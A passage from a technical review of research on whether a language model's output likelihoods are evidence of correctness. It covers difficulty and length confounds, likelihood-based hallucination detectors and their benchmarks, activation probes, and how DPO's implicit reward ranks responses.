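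The link between probability and correctness mostly disappeared when Zenn and Geiping changed how the models produced their responses. Adjusting a method's setting to get more probable responses lowered accuracy about as often as it raised it. No method reliably beat low-temperature sampling, even when they picked each method's best setting with hindsight. Similarly, in machine translation, wider beam searches often produced worse translations.

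These results are compatible. If responses are more probable on easy questions, log-probability will predict accuracy across questions. But changing the decoding method can make responses more probable without making any question easier, so it won't necessarily improve accuracy.

### Easy questions and hard questions

An invented example with five responses to each of two questions shows how this works:

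| | Log-probabilities of right responses | Log-probabilities of wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | −10, −12, −16, −18 | −14 |
| Hard question | −34 | −30, −32, −36, −38 |

A log-probability cutoff of −20 separates the responses to the two questions. Four of the five responses above the cutoff are right, compared with one of the five below it. The evidence ratio for a log-probability above −20 is therefore 4, and the AUROC across all ten responses is 0.80.

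Within either question, however, a right response is more probable than a wrong one in half of the possible pairs. Choosing the most probable response gets the easy question right and the hard one wrong, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as choosing at random.

The AUROC is high because 16 of the 25 pairs of a right and a wrong response match a right answer to the easy question with a wrong answer to the hard one, and the right answer has the higher score in all 16. In a real benchmark with hundreds of questions and one response to each, the two responses in every pair answer different questions, so a good AUROC can come entirely from differences in difficulty.

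Such a score is still evidence of correctness. Someone who sees responses to two different questions, one with a log-probability of −12 and the other −36, has good reason to trust the first more. But the evidence is about how hard each question is, so it would favor a wrong response to the easy question just as strongly. Someone who already knew which question was hard would learn nothing more from the score.

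Zenn and Geiping's results fit this explanation quite well, because the link was mostly positive across questions and close to zero, on average, within them. They don't show that difficulty accounts for the whole link. Showing that would require comparing different questions that are equally difficult, by a measure that doesn't use the model's own probabilities.

### Longer answers

Length could produce the same pattern. If every token in the invented example had a log-probability of −0.1, the responses to the easy question would be 100 to 180 tokens long and those to the hard question 300 to 380. The total log-probability would then reflect only that hard problems take more tokens to solve. Dividing by length would give all ten responses the same score and reduce the AUROC to 0.5.

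Zenn and Geiping repeated their analysis with the average log-probability per token. The rank correlations within datasets hardly changed, so length is unlikely to be the main explanation. Some results for decoding methods changed direction, particularly for beam search, which produced unusually long responses, but there was still no consistent link across methods.

Length also matters when a model chooses between answers to the same question, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of advanced mathematics questions with three options each, uses length-normalized scores.

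Normalization can also make a ranking worse. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo", which they counted as correct, 0.012. The wrong answer "BMW Group" had a probability of only 0.001, but it was longer, so normalization raised its score more, to 0.114, just above the 0.110 for "Volvo".

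### Several answers to one question

Zenn and Geiping compared answers to the same question by drawing 32 responses to each prompt and computing a rank correlation between log-probability and correctness. The correlations were spread symmetrically around zero, and only MATH500 had a positive average.

Some of the spread is due to chance. Even if probability and correctness were unrelated, the correlation over 32 responses would typically differ from zero by about 0.18. But chance would shift the average over a few hundred questions by only about 0.01, so even a small consistent link should have shown up.

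An average correlation of zero can result from positive and negative correlations that cancel out. Suppose 24 of the 32 responses to a question reach the same answer and have higher log-probabilities than the other eight. The correlation between log-probability and correctness is positive if the common answer is right, and negative if it is wrong and one of the other eight is right. In both cases, the answer the model favors has the higher likelihood, which is evidence of correctness only on questions where the model tends to be right.

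Zenn and Geiping found that the correlation tended to be higher on questions that the model answered correctly more often, as this explanation implies, although the results varied widely. Across combinations of model, dataset and method, the correlation within a dataset also rose with accuracy (r = 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones).

The sampling may also have made the correlation between probability and correctness look weaker than it is. Zenn and Geiping drew these responses at a temperature of 0.25, which raises the odds between any two tokens to the fourth power. This makes improbable responses rare, and if those are the ones most often wrong, a sample with few of them will show a weaker correlation.

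Taubenfeld and colleagues did find a weak positive link within questions, but their experiment differed in several ways that could explain this. Two of their four benchmarks were mathematics, where Zenn and Geiping also found a positive average. The largest model Taubenfeld and colleagues tested had 123 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for Zenn and Geiping. They also counted every pair of a right and a wrong response equally, so questions with an even mix had more weight. A question with 15 right and 15 wrong responses contributes 225 pairs, while one with 29 right and one wrong contributes 29.

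Short factual answers give a clearer positive result. Gekhman and colleagues asked three instruction-tuned models about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each at a temperature of 1. They then compared ways of choosing one answer:

| Choice of answer | Accuracy, average of three models |
|---|---|
| A random sample | 13.3% |
| The most likely token at each step | 21.2% |
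| The most common sample | 22.0% |
| The most probable sample | 22.3% |
| A right answer whenever the samples include one | 44.3% |

On the questions where at least one sample was right, choosing by likelihood gave a right answer about half the time, compared with 30% for choosing a sample at random. Likelihood was therefore evidence of which answer to a given question was right. But it did little better than choosing the most common answer, which is expected when answers are short and probable ones come up often.

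The models' internal activations also seemed to contain more information about correctness than their likelihoods did. Gekhman and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these activations to predict whether an answer was right. For all three models and all four kinds of question, it ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than likelihood did. Unlike the raw likelihoods, though, the classifier had the advantage of training on labeled examples.

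### Mathematics and factual recall

Likelihood may be a better guide to correctness in mathematics because solutions can go wrong in many ways, while factual questions more often have a single tempting error, as in the BMW engine example. In the experiments with very small models described earlier, scattered errors did much less harm than consistent ones.

A wrong step in a written solution may also make the later steps harder to predict, whereas a wrong name at the end of a short answer has no text after it that could show this effect. These studies don't directly support either explanation. How well probability predicts correctness also varies among multiple-choice benchmarks. In Plaut and colleagues' tests, AUROC was much lower on WinoGrande than on the other benchmarks, although accuracy was similar.

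### Ranking and the loss of calibration

Zenn and Geiping were somewhat surprised that post-trained models showed the more consistent link, because base models are usually better calibrated, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found. But good ranking doesn't require good calibration. In Plaut and colleagues' tests, for example, Llama 3 70B was overconfident but ranked its answers well.

However, Huang and colleagues' counts, discussed earlier, suggested that tuning made the ranking worse on short factual questions, so we can't conclude that post-training improves the ranking in general.

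Differences in the prompts probably explain part of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues gave their base models worked examples, while Zenn and Geiping gave theirs only instructions, such as to put the final answer in a box. A base model can respond with highly probable text that ignores such instructions, and an automatic grader will mark it wrong. This would weaken or reverse the link between probability and correctness even if the model's knowledge were unchanged. Zenn and Geiping suggest a similar explanation for the negative results on IFEval, which tests only instruction following.

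Plaut and colleagues had the same problem. They left out base models because many did not answer consistently in the required format, so their study shows that chat models contain ranking information, but not how much of it tuning removed or added.

### Short responses from small models

Zenn and Geiping limited responses to 3,072 tokens because some of the decoding methods need a lot of computing power. They also switched off the "thinking" mode of the post-trained Qwen3 models, in which a model writes out long reasoning before its reply. With thinking on and the same limit, accuracy often fell on three of the six benchmarks, mostly because the models ran out of tokens before reaching an answer.

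The length limit could also have inflated the link between probability and correctness within datasets. A solution that gets cut off has no final answer, so it counts as wrong, and its total log-probability is probably among the lowest because it is so long. Even a few such responses would make low probability look like a sign of error. The per-token analysis removes much of this effect, and its rank correlations are similar, which suggests that cut-off responses were not the main cause of the link.

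None of their models had more than 8 billion parameters. Plaut and colleagues included larger ones, but compressed the open models to four-bit precision and could not test OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, because the company's interface did not provide their token probabilities. They expect discrimination to keep improving with capability, but their evidence comes from chat models released by 2024 that answered with a single letter. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so the probability of the final letter may mostly reflect what the model has just written. If a long solution concludes that the answer is B, the letter B will be very likely whether or not the solution is correct.

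## Hallucination detectors built on likelihood

A hallucination detector estimates how likely each response is to contain false or unsupported statements. Many detectors compute this estimate from the model's own probabilities, so they can work only if those probabilities carry information about correctness. They differ mainly in how they handle two weaknesses of likelihood. It depends on wording and length, and a tuned model can assign a probability near 1 to a wrong answer.

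### Four detectors

The simplest detector uses perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The model answers once, and the detector flags the answer as a possible hallucination if its perplexity is high. Perplexity ranks answers in exactly the reverse order of length-normalized likelihood, so it has the same weaknesses. For example, a few easily predicted words at the end of an answer lower its perplexity and make it look more trustworthy.

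Length-normalized entropy measures how predictable the model's answers to a question are in general. The model answers $K$ times, and the detector averages the negative log-probability per token over all the answers:

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{T_k}\log p(y^{(k)} \mid x)$$

Here $y^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th answer and $T_k$ is its length in tokens.

P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a second prompt that shows the model the question and its proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The detector uses the probability that the next token is "True". Models have several tokens for the same word, such as "True" and "TRUE", so *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* adds up the probabilities of the variants of "True" and divides by the total for all variants of "True" and "False". If the variants of "True" total 0.45 and those of "False"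 total 0.15, the score is 0.75. This is still a likelihood, but of a verdict on the answer rather than of the answer itself, so the answer's length doesn't enter the calculation directly.

Semantic entropy tries to remove the effect of wording. It takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, at a temperature high enough for them to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A separate model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, compares each new answer with a representative of every existing group. The answer joins a group if each of the two follows from the other. If it fits nowhere, it starts a new group.
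3. Compute the spread over the groups, where $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c) \log p(c)$$

### Ten answers to one question

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Canada?" ten times. Seven answers mean Ottawa, two mean Toronto and one means Montreal. The semantic entropy is

$$0.7 \times 0.357 + 0.2 \times 1.609 + 0.1 \times 2.303 \approx 0.80$$

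Semantic entropy is measured in nats here because the logarithms are natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. Ten answers that all mean Ottawa give zero, even if the model phrases each differently. A rare phrasing would raise perplexity and so count as a warning, but it doesn't affect semantic entropy.

Ten answers that all mean Toronto also give a score of zero, which indicates certainty even though the answers are false, because the formula uses only the sizes of the groups. The score doesn't depend on which answer the user sees either. With a 7-2-1 split, it is 0.80 whether the system displays "Ottawa" or "Toronto".

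*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., *Nature*, 2024) made the method well known. Its stated scope is arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, rather than errors a model makes consistently. That excludes a wrong answer of "Toronto" in all ten samples, and the knuckle myth if a model repeats it every time. How much this matters in practice depends on how many of a tuned model's errors are consistent.

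### Comparisons on a common benchmark

Detector papers often use different models, prompts and question sets, which makes their results hard to compare. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors on the same responses from four instruction-tuned models. The 17 datasets range from trivia to mathematics, programming and summaries. The detectors that need several samples all shared the same five. These are the AUROCs for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the datasets:

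| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.664 | 0.732 | 0.648 | 0.686 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.684 | 0.680 | 0.648 | 0.647 |
| P(True) | 0.672 | 0.697 | 0.718 | 0.706 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.621 | 0.603 | 0.588 | 0.584 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.692 | 0.653 | 0.609 | 0.627 |
| Confidence the model states as a number | 0.580 | 0.638 | 0.595 | 0.618 |

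All of these signals carry some information, but none is strong. Surprisingly, semantic entropy did worse than perplexity on every model, even though it requires five extra responses per question. It also did worse than word overlap, which uses the same samples but ignores meaning. So the samples must have contained information that this version of semantic entropy did not capture.

A likely reason is that OpenHalDet weights each sample by the likelihood of its whole sequence instead of counting samples equally. For long responses, these likelihoods differ enormously. Suppose five solutions to a mathematics problem reach five different answers and have log-probabilities of −60, −64, −68, −72 and −76. Counting gives an entropy of 1.61 nats, the maximum. Weighting by likelihood puts 98% of the weight on one solution and gives 0.09 nats, which suggests near certainty even though all five answers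 differ.

The results fit this explanation. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.79. On grade-school math problems with written solutions, its AUROC was 0.50 to 0.55, compared with 0.66 to 0.72 for word overlap. The low averages in the table are therefore weak evidence against the version that counts samples.

Length-normalized entropy has a similar problem. The formula given for it averages whole-sequence log-likelihoods without dividing by length. When those likelihoods are missing, the code uses only the main response, which gives the same ranking as perplexity. This seems to have happened often with Qwen3 8B, where the two detectors have identical AUROCs on 13 of the 17 datasets.

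*TruthfulQA*, which tests common misconceptions, is harder for all of these methods. The four likelihood-based detectors had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.69 on it. Even those figures may be too high. The benchmark's results include hundreds of AUROCs, many barely above 0.5 but none below it, although chance alone should push some weak detectors below 0.5. If the analysis reversed scores that pointed the wrong way, a detector that scored misconceptions as slightly more likely to be correct than true answers would end up with an AUROC slightly above 0.5.

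### How the labels affect the results

An AUROC depends on which answers are labeled wrong, and the labeling method can favor one detector over another. In OpenHalDet, GPT-4o-mini compared each response with a list of acceptable answers and, where available, a list of known wrong ones. It labeled each response correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and the analysis excluded the abstentions.

The same procedure covered programming tasks, where running the code would have been a more direct test. A judge that compares programs with a reference solution may reject a working program because it takes an unusual approach. Unusual programs also tend to have low likelihoods, so these mistakes would make perplexity look better at finding errors than it is.

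Labels can matter even when humans make them. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 scores on three chat models and four tasks, each with its own definition of an error:

- For responses based on a supplied document, human annotators marked statements that the document contradicted or did not support. A true statement counts as a hallucination if the document doesn't support it.
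- For short factual questions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model compared each answer with a reference answer.
- For long factual responses, the same model checked each claim against Wikipedia passages. The quality score combined the share of claims that had support with the number of supported claims, up to a quota of 32.
- For questions about things that don't exist, the error was failing to reject the premise.

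In tests, the link between the detectors' scores and hallucination varied widely and was often weak. Many of the scores worked well in some settings, but in others only a few did or the results changed from model to model. The ranking of the scores also changed, although several poor ones stayed near the bottom. Some methods that require a lot of computation ranked responses in almost the same order as methods that require little.

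Only the short factual questions come close to testing whether likelihood is evidence of correctness. The score for long responses, for example, can penalize brevity. A response with ten claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 10/32. The harmonic mean of the two is 0.48, below the cutoff of 0.5, so the response counts as an error although nothing in it is false. Short responses tend to have high total likelihoods, so this rule puts detectors that use the total at a disadvantage. Agnimo and colleagues included response length as a baseline to help separate such effects. They tested Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2, which are several generations old.

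### When asking the model helps

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these labeling problems because they have an answer key. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* used them to test whether P(True) adds anything to likelihood. Each model chose the option with the highest average log-probability per token, then judged whether its choice was correct.

On the science questions in ARC-Challenge, the gain could be large. Qwen2.5 7B's AUROC was 0.555 with length-normalized likelihood and 0.886 with P(True). On *TruthfulQA*, the results were mixed:

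| Model, on *TruthfulQA* | AUROC, length-normalized likelihood | AUROC, P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.611 | 0.548 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.562 | 0.363 |

TinyLlama was more confident in its wrong choices than in its right ones 64% of the time, so a high P(True) was evidence against its answer. Rewording the prompt to present the task as an audit raised the smaller Qwen model's score from 0.548 to 0.620, slightly above its likelihood score.

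Part of the gain on ARC-Challenge reflects a weak baseline. The baseline scores each option by the likelihood of its full text divided by its length, and its AUROC of 0.555 is close to guessing. The plain sum of log-probabilities requires no extra computation and was often the better choice on *TruthfulQA*. However, it sometimes selects different answers, so its AUROC is calculated on a different set of right and wrong choices.

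The contrast between the two question sets has a plausible explanation, though the experiment didn't test it. Asking a separate question about a wrong option can expose the mistake if the model picked that option because its wording happens to be likely. The question is less likely to help if the model picked a myth that its training text repeats as fact, because its answer will draw on the same text. Qwen2.5 7B still improved on both sets, but much less on *TruthfulQA*.

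### When tuned models repeat their mistakes

Preference tuning could especially harm detectors that rely on disagreement among sampled answers. If tuning concentrates probability on one answer, the samples agree more, whether or not that answer is right. Huang and colleagues report this kind of failure for semantic entropy, which had an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in instruction-tuned ones, barely better than guessing. They also sampled ten new answers at a temperature of 0.7 and found that 68.4% of the tuned models' confident errors recurred.

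The 68.4% is the share of confident errors that recur, not of all errors. An error counts as confident if its average token probability is at least 0.95. Such errors are likely to recur by definition. A three-token answer with an average token probability of 0.95 has a total probability of 0.86, so the model should give it about six times in seven at a temperature of 1, and more often at 0.7. By model, the share is 68.4% for Mistral-7B and 72.3% for Qwen3-8B.

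Huang and colleagues don't specify which answers the 0.78 and 0.51 come from. Another of their tests, limited to answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, gives a clue. It compared 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each model:

| Score, among answers at 0.95 or above | Mistral-7B, tuned | Qwen3-8B, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.535 | 0.516 |
| Average token probability | 0.661 | 0.723 |
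| Entropy of the final layer's predictions | 0.686 | 0.732 |

The AUROCs for agreement are close to 0.51, so the headline figure may also describe confident answers only. Results from other studies also suggest this. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) measured semantic entropy on answers from three instruction-tuned models without selecting for confidence. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.745 for Mistral-7B, 0.778 for Llama 3 8B and 0.732 for Qwen2.5 7B. The four tuned models in OpenHalDet had similar AUROCs on TriviaQA.

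Semantic entropy therefore still works moderately well on tuned models' trivia answers as a whole. The drop from 0.78 to 0.51 is probably larger than the effect of tuning itself, unless the base models' answers were selected the same way. The base models made so few confident errors that a matched comparison would include few cases.

The failure among confident answers is still a practical problem because a system is most likely to accept those answers. Raising the temperature didn't solve it, since the answers became more varied but not much more informative. At a temperature of 1, only 44% of Mistral-7B's confident errors persisted, but the right answer appeared in just 12% of new samples, and the AUROC for agreement reached only 0.548.

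Likelihood did better than agreement in this range, probably because it is a finer measure. Two short answers with average token probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99 will often both produce ten matching samples, so they get the same agreement score even though their likelihoods differ. Standard DPO also seems to reduce how well agreement detects errors more than it needs to. On confident answers, agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.508 after standard DPO and 0.658 after training with the capped margin described earlier.

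### Training a model to vary its answers

Another response is to change the model so that its errors become easier to detect. Li, Dai and Li began by asking Llama 3 8B a set of reading questions ten times each. For about 12% of its wrong answers, the model produced the same output all ten times, so semantic entropy can't detect these errors.

Their remedy is to train the model to express the same answer in different ways. In the supervised fine-tuning version, a language model writes several paraphrases of each correct answer and checks that they keep its meaning. The model being tuned then learns from all of them. In the DPO version, each response is a list of answers, and the model learns to prefer lists of varied paraphrases over lists of near-copies.

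The training encourages different wording and never rewards different meanings, so it isn't obvious why this should help. The idea is that a model can reword an answer it has learned without changing the meaning, but will produce different answers if it hasn't learned one. Li, Dai and Li report this pattern. After training, outputs became more varied everywhere, but their meanings diverged mainly on questions the model got wrong.

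Averaging their AUROCs over three models and three question sets shows how much it helped:

| Training | Average AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.712 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.736 |
| Fine-tuning on paraphrases | 0.749 |
| DPO on varied lists | 0.746 |
| Fine-tuning on paraphrases, then DPO | 0.761 |

The combined method gained 0.049, but ordinary fine-tuning gained 0.024 without any attempt at diversity, so about half of the improvement may have nothing to do with diversity. Individual results were also uneven. On the SQuAD reading questions, Mistral-7B did better with ordinary fine-tuning (0.749) than with paraphrases (0.710) or varied lists (0.698).

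The correctness labels may have favored semantic entropy here. An answer was labeled correct if it matched the reference exactly or if a language-inference model classified it as following from the reference. Semantic entropy uses the same kind of model to group answers. If such a model fails to recognize an unusual phrasing of the right answer, it can mark the answer wrong and also split the samples into extra groups. The detector is then counted as detecting an error when the answer was right. Training on paraphrases produces more unusual phrasings, so it could increase this effect.

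The method also works only when the model's probability is spread over answers with different meanings. If nearly all of it is on the myth that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, paraphrase training may produce ten different wordings of that myth, but they would form a single group and the semantic entropy would still be zero.

### Reading the model's activations

A model's internal activations may contain information that its output probabilities don't show, as Gekhman and colleagues found when they ranked several answers to the same question. A probe is a small classifier meant to extract this information. Researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record the activations at a chosen layer and token, and train the classifier to predict which answers are wrong.

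Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, showed that the choice of token matters a great deal. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. They used a language model to find these exact answer tokens, then compared probes at those tokens with scores based on the tested model's outputs. They labeled most answers by automatically comparing them with reference answers, and they left out refusals.

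| AUROC | Lowest token score, whole response | Lowest token score, exact answer | P(True), exact answer | Probe, exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, trivia | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

Both models are instruction-tuned. The token scores are logits, the raw values behind the probabilities. Using only the exact answer's tokens improved the logit results in all four rows, sometimes by more than the further switch from logits to a probe. So some of the apparent weakness of output scores comes from averaging over words that don't affect correctness, or from using the score of the least expected of those words.

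Probes may also help with confident errors. Huang and colleagues trained probes to separate right from wrong among answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. After ten passes of standard DPO on Mistral-7B, the probes still had AUROCs between 0.735 and 0.804, depending on the layer, so the model's activations continued to distinguish many answers that sampling could not. The exact values are uncertain because the paper's three models may have shared one set of answers. The test used 2,000 confident errors, more than the paper counts elsewhere for two of the models.

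In OpenHalDet, a probe called SAPLMA averaged 0.733 to 0.784 across the four models, better than any likelihood-based detector in the table above. But unlike perplexity, P(True) and semantic entropy, a probe needs labeled examples. SAPLMA was trained on 60% of each dataset and tested on another 20% of the same dataset. On *TruthfulQA*, it scored 0.75 to 0.86. The model's activations may contain information about truth that likelihood lacks, or the probe may have learned what myths look like in that dataset.

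Testing a probe on a new dataset would help to tell these explanations apart. When Orgad and colleagues did this, their probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as different kinds of factual recall. On tasks that need other skills, such as judging the sentiment of a review, the probes were no better than scores based on the model's logits, and sometimes worse. The researchers conclude that models encode several distinct notions of truth and advise caution in using trained detectors. A probe is therefore most useful to a developer who has labeled answers from the same task, and someone who faces unfamiliar questions can't assume that it will beat likelihood.

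## Experiments on the implicit reward

Most hallucination detectors use only the tuned model's probabilities. The implicit reward also uses the reference model's probabilities, and in theory it reflects only what the training data rewarded. Whether it is evidence of correctness depends on what the data rewarded and how well the reward carries over to new answers.

### Do tuned models rank responses as raters did?

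Each preference pair labels one response as preferred, so researchers can check whether a tuned model ranks that response higher. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher likelihood, and reward accuracy is the share in which it has the higher implicit reward.

The tuned model's likelihoods and the implicit reward can rank answers differently. In the earlier knuckle example, the myth was still slightly more likely than the correct answer after tuning, but the correct answer had the higher implicit reward.

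*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured ranking accuracy in released models such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO. Most scored below 60% on common preference datasets, where guessing gives 50%. On AlpacaFarm, four models scored 40–42% with the sum of log-probabilities and 53–54% after length normalization.

Preferred responses are usually longer, and each extra token lowers the summed log-likelihood, so a score of 40% doesn't mean that tuning taught these models the opposite of what raters wanted. Scores on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses to each prompt, are low partly because a model got credit only for ranking all four correctly, which random guessing would do about 4% of the time.

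Chen and colleagues also used the formula for the optimum of preference tuning to calculate the ranking accuracy that perfect training would give. On AlpacaFarm, with the plain sum, the median accuracy over a range of $\beta$ values was 93% to 99%. These figures are probably too high, because the calculation treats a unanimous vote by a few raters as nearly certain, but even much lower figures would be well above the accuracy measured in real models.

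### Why DPO seldom reverses the reference model's order

Let $c$ be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus its log-probability for the preferred one, so that $c$ is positive when the reference model has the pair in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues prove that the tuned likelihoods are in the right order exactly when the DPO loss on that pair is at most

$$-\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

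Under the definition of the loss, the margin $u$ between the two implicit rewards equals $\beta$ times the tuned model's log-probability gap, plus $\beta c$. The tuned gap is therefore positive only if $u$ exceeds $\beta c$.

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the threshold quickly becomes very demanding:

| Reference model's error, $c$ | Loss needed to correct the order | Share of raters whose preference would justify it |
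|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.47 | 62% |
| 20 | 0.13 | 88% |
| 50 | 0.007 | 99% |

Every pair starts training with a loss of 0.69. A log-probability error of 20 is not large for long responses. If each token has an average log-probability of −1, a preferred response that is 20 tokens longer than the rejected one will have a log-probability 20 lower. If only 70% of raters preferred the longer response, even perfect training would leave the rejected response more likely.

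Short answers are much easier to reorder. In the first section's example, the arthritis myth was about six times as likely as the correct answer, so $c$ is 1.8 and the loss only has to fall to 0.61.

In practice, tuning corrected few ranking errors. Chen and colleagues ran DPO on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with conversations that Anthropic collected and raters compared. When Pythia 2.8B reached its lowest loss on unseen pairs, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model had ranked in the wrong order. Yet the reward margins kept growing, except on pairs whose correct order the model unlearned. So on many pairs, the implicit reward must have favored the preferred response while the likelihood still favored the rejected one.

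A tuned model's likelihoods mostly rank long responses in the same order as the reference model's. Low ranking accuracy shows that raters' preferences have little influence on that order, but it doesn't show that the implicit reward failed to learn them. Chen and colleagues consider the likelihood order more important in practice because models generate text from their likelihoods.

### Higher likelihood without better responses

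Some developers add a term to the DPO loss that keeps preferred responses likely, which prevents the likelihood displacement described earlier. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that give preferred responses higher likelihoods also write better ones. They tuned two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO and two related methods. At intervals during training, they measured the average log-probability of preferred responses in held-out pairs. They also used a reward model to compare the tuned models' responses to 433 prompts with responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models.

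The best checkpoints usually had middling likelihoods for preferred responses. Raising these likelihoods further, or widening the gap between them and the likelihoods of rejected responses, often made the output worse. Shi and colleagues call this likelihood over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a related pattern in models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, where DPO and two similar methods all over-optimized as the tuned model moved away from its reference model. Chen and colleagues similarly found that ranking accuracy rose early in training along with the rate at which a judge preferred the model's responses, but later kept rising while that rate fell.

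For factual recall, by contrast, checkpoints that gave preferred responses higher likelihoods also answered more accurately on about 11,600 questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The trend was similar when GPT-4o graded the answers, so strict string matching doesn't seem to explain it. Shi and colleagues suggest that models with higher likelihoods recall facts better, while those with lower likelihoods produce more varied writing.

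In this study, "better output" means a higher score from a reward model, which measures approval, so the conflict is between approval and factual accuracy. The checkpoints whose responses scored highest were not the ones that recalled the most facts. But the study compares whole models and doesn't test whether the likelier of two answers from the same model is more often right.

### Training labels and the reward formula

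An implicit reward could fail to track truth because its training labels rewarded something else, or because a ratio of two likelihoods is a poor way to judge answers. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing either the labels or the formula while holding the other fixed.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same starting models, on the same pairs and with the same loss. An explicit reward model, the kind used in RLHF, computes its score from an internal representation of the whole response.

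The experiments started from a common suspicion that, when correct answers are hard to find but easy to check, a model can't learn to check them through its implicit reward unless it also learns to write them. The suspicion comes from the formula, because training can raise the implicit reward of a correct answer only by raising that answer's likelihood relative to the reference model.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can place every correct response at least $\delta$ above every wrong one even if the total probability of correct responses grows by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so a total that starts at one in a trillion need not exceed 22 in a billion. The model would then almost never write a correct answer, even though its implicit reward ranks every correct answer above every wrong one.

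They then tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are hard to find in general but easy to check. Each prompt described a network, the preferred response was a valid route and the rejected response was an invalid one. After Pythia-1B was trained on these pairs, its implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of unseen pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model. The implicit reward model wrote no valid route for any network in the training or test sets.

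The formula therefore doesn't prevent an implicit reward from tracking correctness. But the labels here recorded correctness exactly, and every response was the same kind of list. Natural text has many more features besides correctness that a reward could learn.

### Agreement in different words

In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that expressed agreement, which they labeled as preferred, and four that expressed disagreement. They tested the rewards on the same responses and on paraphrases with different words, using four starting models:

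| Responses in the test | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, new prompts | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrases, training prompts | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrases, new prompts | 100% | 1.9% |

Guessing would score 50%, so a score of about 2% means the implicit reward almost always ranked the paraphrased disagreement higher, although its training had rewarded agreement.

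This can happen because tokens compete for probability. Suppose the training responses are "Yes, I agree" and "No, I disagree", and the paraphrases are "Sure, I concur" and "Nope, I dissent". After an opening that signals agreement, the model initially gives "agree" a probability of 0.6 and "concur" 0.4. Training raises "agree" to 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for "concur". After an opening that signals disagreement, training lowers "disagree" from 0.6 to 0.2, and "dissent" rises from 0.4 to 0.8. With $\beta$ at 0.1, these words contribute the following to the implicit reward:

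| Final word | Agreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | "agree": +0.04 | "disagree": −0.11 |
| Paraphrased | "concur": −0.14 | "dissent": +0.07 |

The implicit reward ranks the training responses correctly but the paraphrases incorrectly. The paraphrases' opening words, "Sure" and "Nope", don't correct the ranking. They appear in the same position and neither occurs in the training responses, so training shifts their probabilities about equally.

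Razin and colleagues derive this effect for the case where training changes only the model's final layer. After a small training step, the change in a new response's implicit reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. When the tokens match and their contexts are similar, a preferred training response raises the new response's reward. When the tokens differ but either could plausibly replace the other, as synonyms can, a preferred training response tends to lower the new response's reward.

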